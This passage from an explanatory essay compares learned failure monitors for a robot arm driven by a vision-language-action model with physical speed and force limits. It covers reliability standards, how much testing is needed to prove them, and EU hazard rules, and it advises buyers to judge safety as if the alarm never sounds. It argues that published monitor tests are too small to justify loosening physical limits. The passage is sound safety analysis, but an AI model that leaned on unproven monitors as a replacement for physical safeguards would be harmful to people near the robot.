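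Another reason is the amount of evidence needed. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. For a speed limiter, engineers can instead analyse the components and duplicate the critical ones. This is much harder for VLA-TuG, which has 6.6 million learned parameters. The comparison is not exact, because most of the failures that a monitor misses hurt nobody, but a test with a few hundred failures is still far from the usual standard of proof.

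The EU regulation also supports the cautious position. It requires manufacturers to first remove or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks.

But limits on force and speed do not prevent every injury. A slow, gentle arm can still spill boiling water on someone or hand a patient the wrong medicine. A monitor that detects a poor grip on the kettle could help in a way that a speed limit cannot. The two positions conflict mainly when a company wants to loosen a physical limit because it has a monitor, for example by letting the arm move faster near people. Published tests of such monitors are far too small to justify that.

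A buyer can check how much a robot's safety depends on its monitor by assuming the alarm never sounds. If the robot could then seriously injure someone, it needs a barrier, a different tool or an easier task, however well the monitor did in testing. If the worst outcome is a broken glass, the buyer can decide whether the monitor is reliable enough by comparing the cost of the operator's time with the cost of the glasses.
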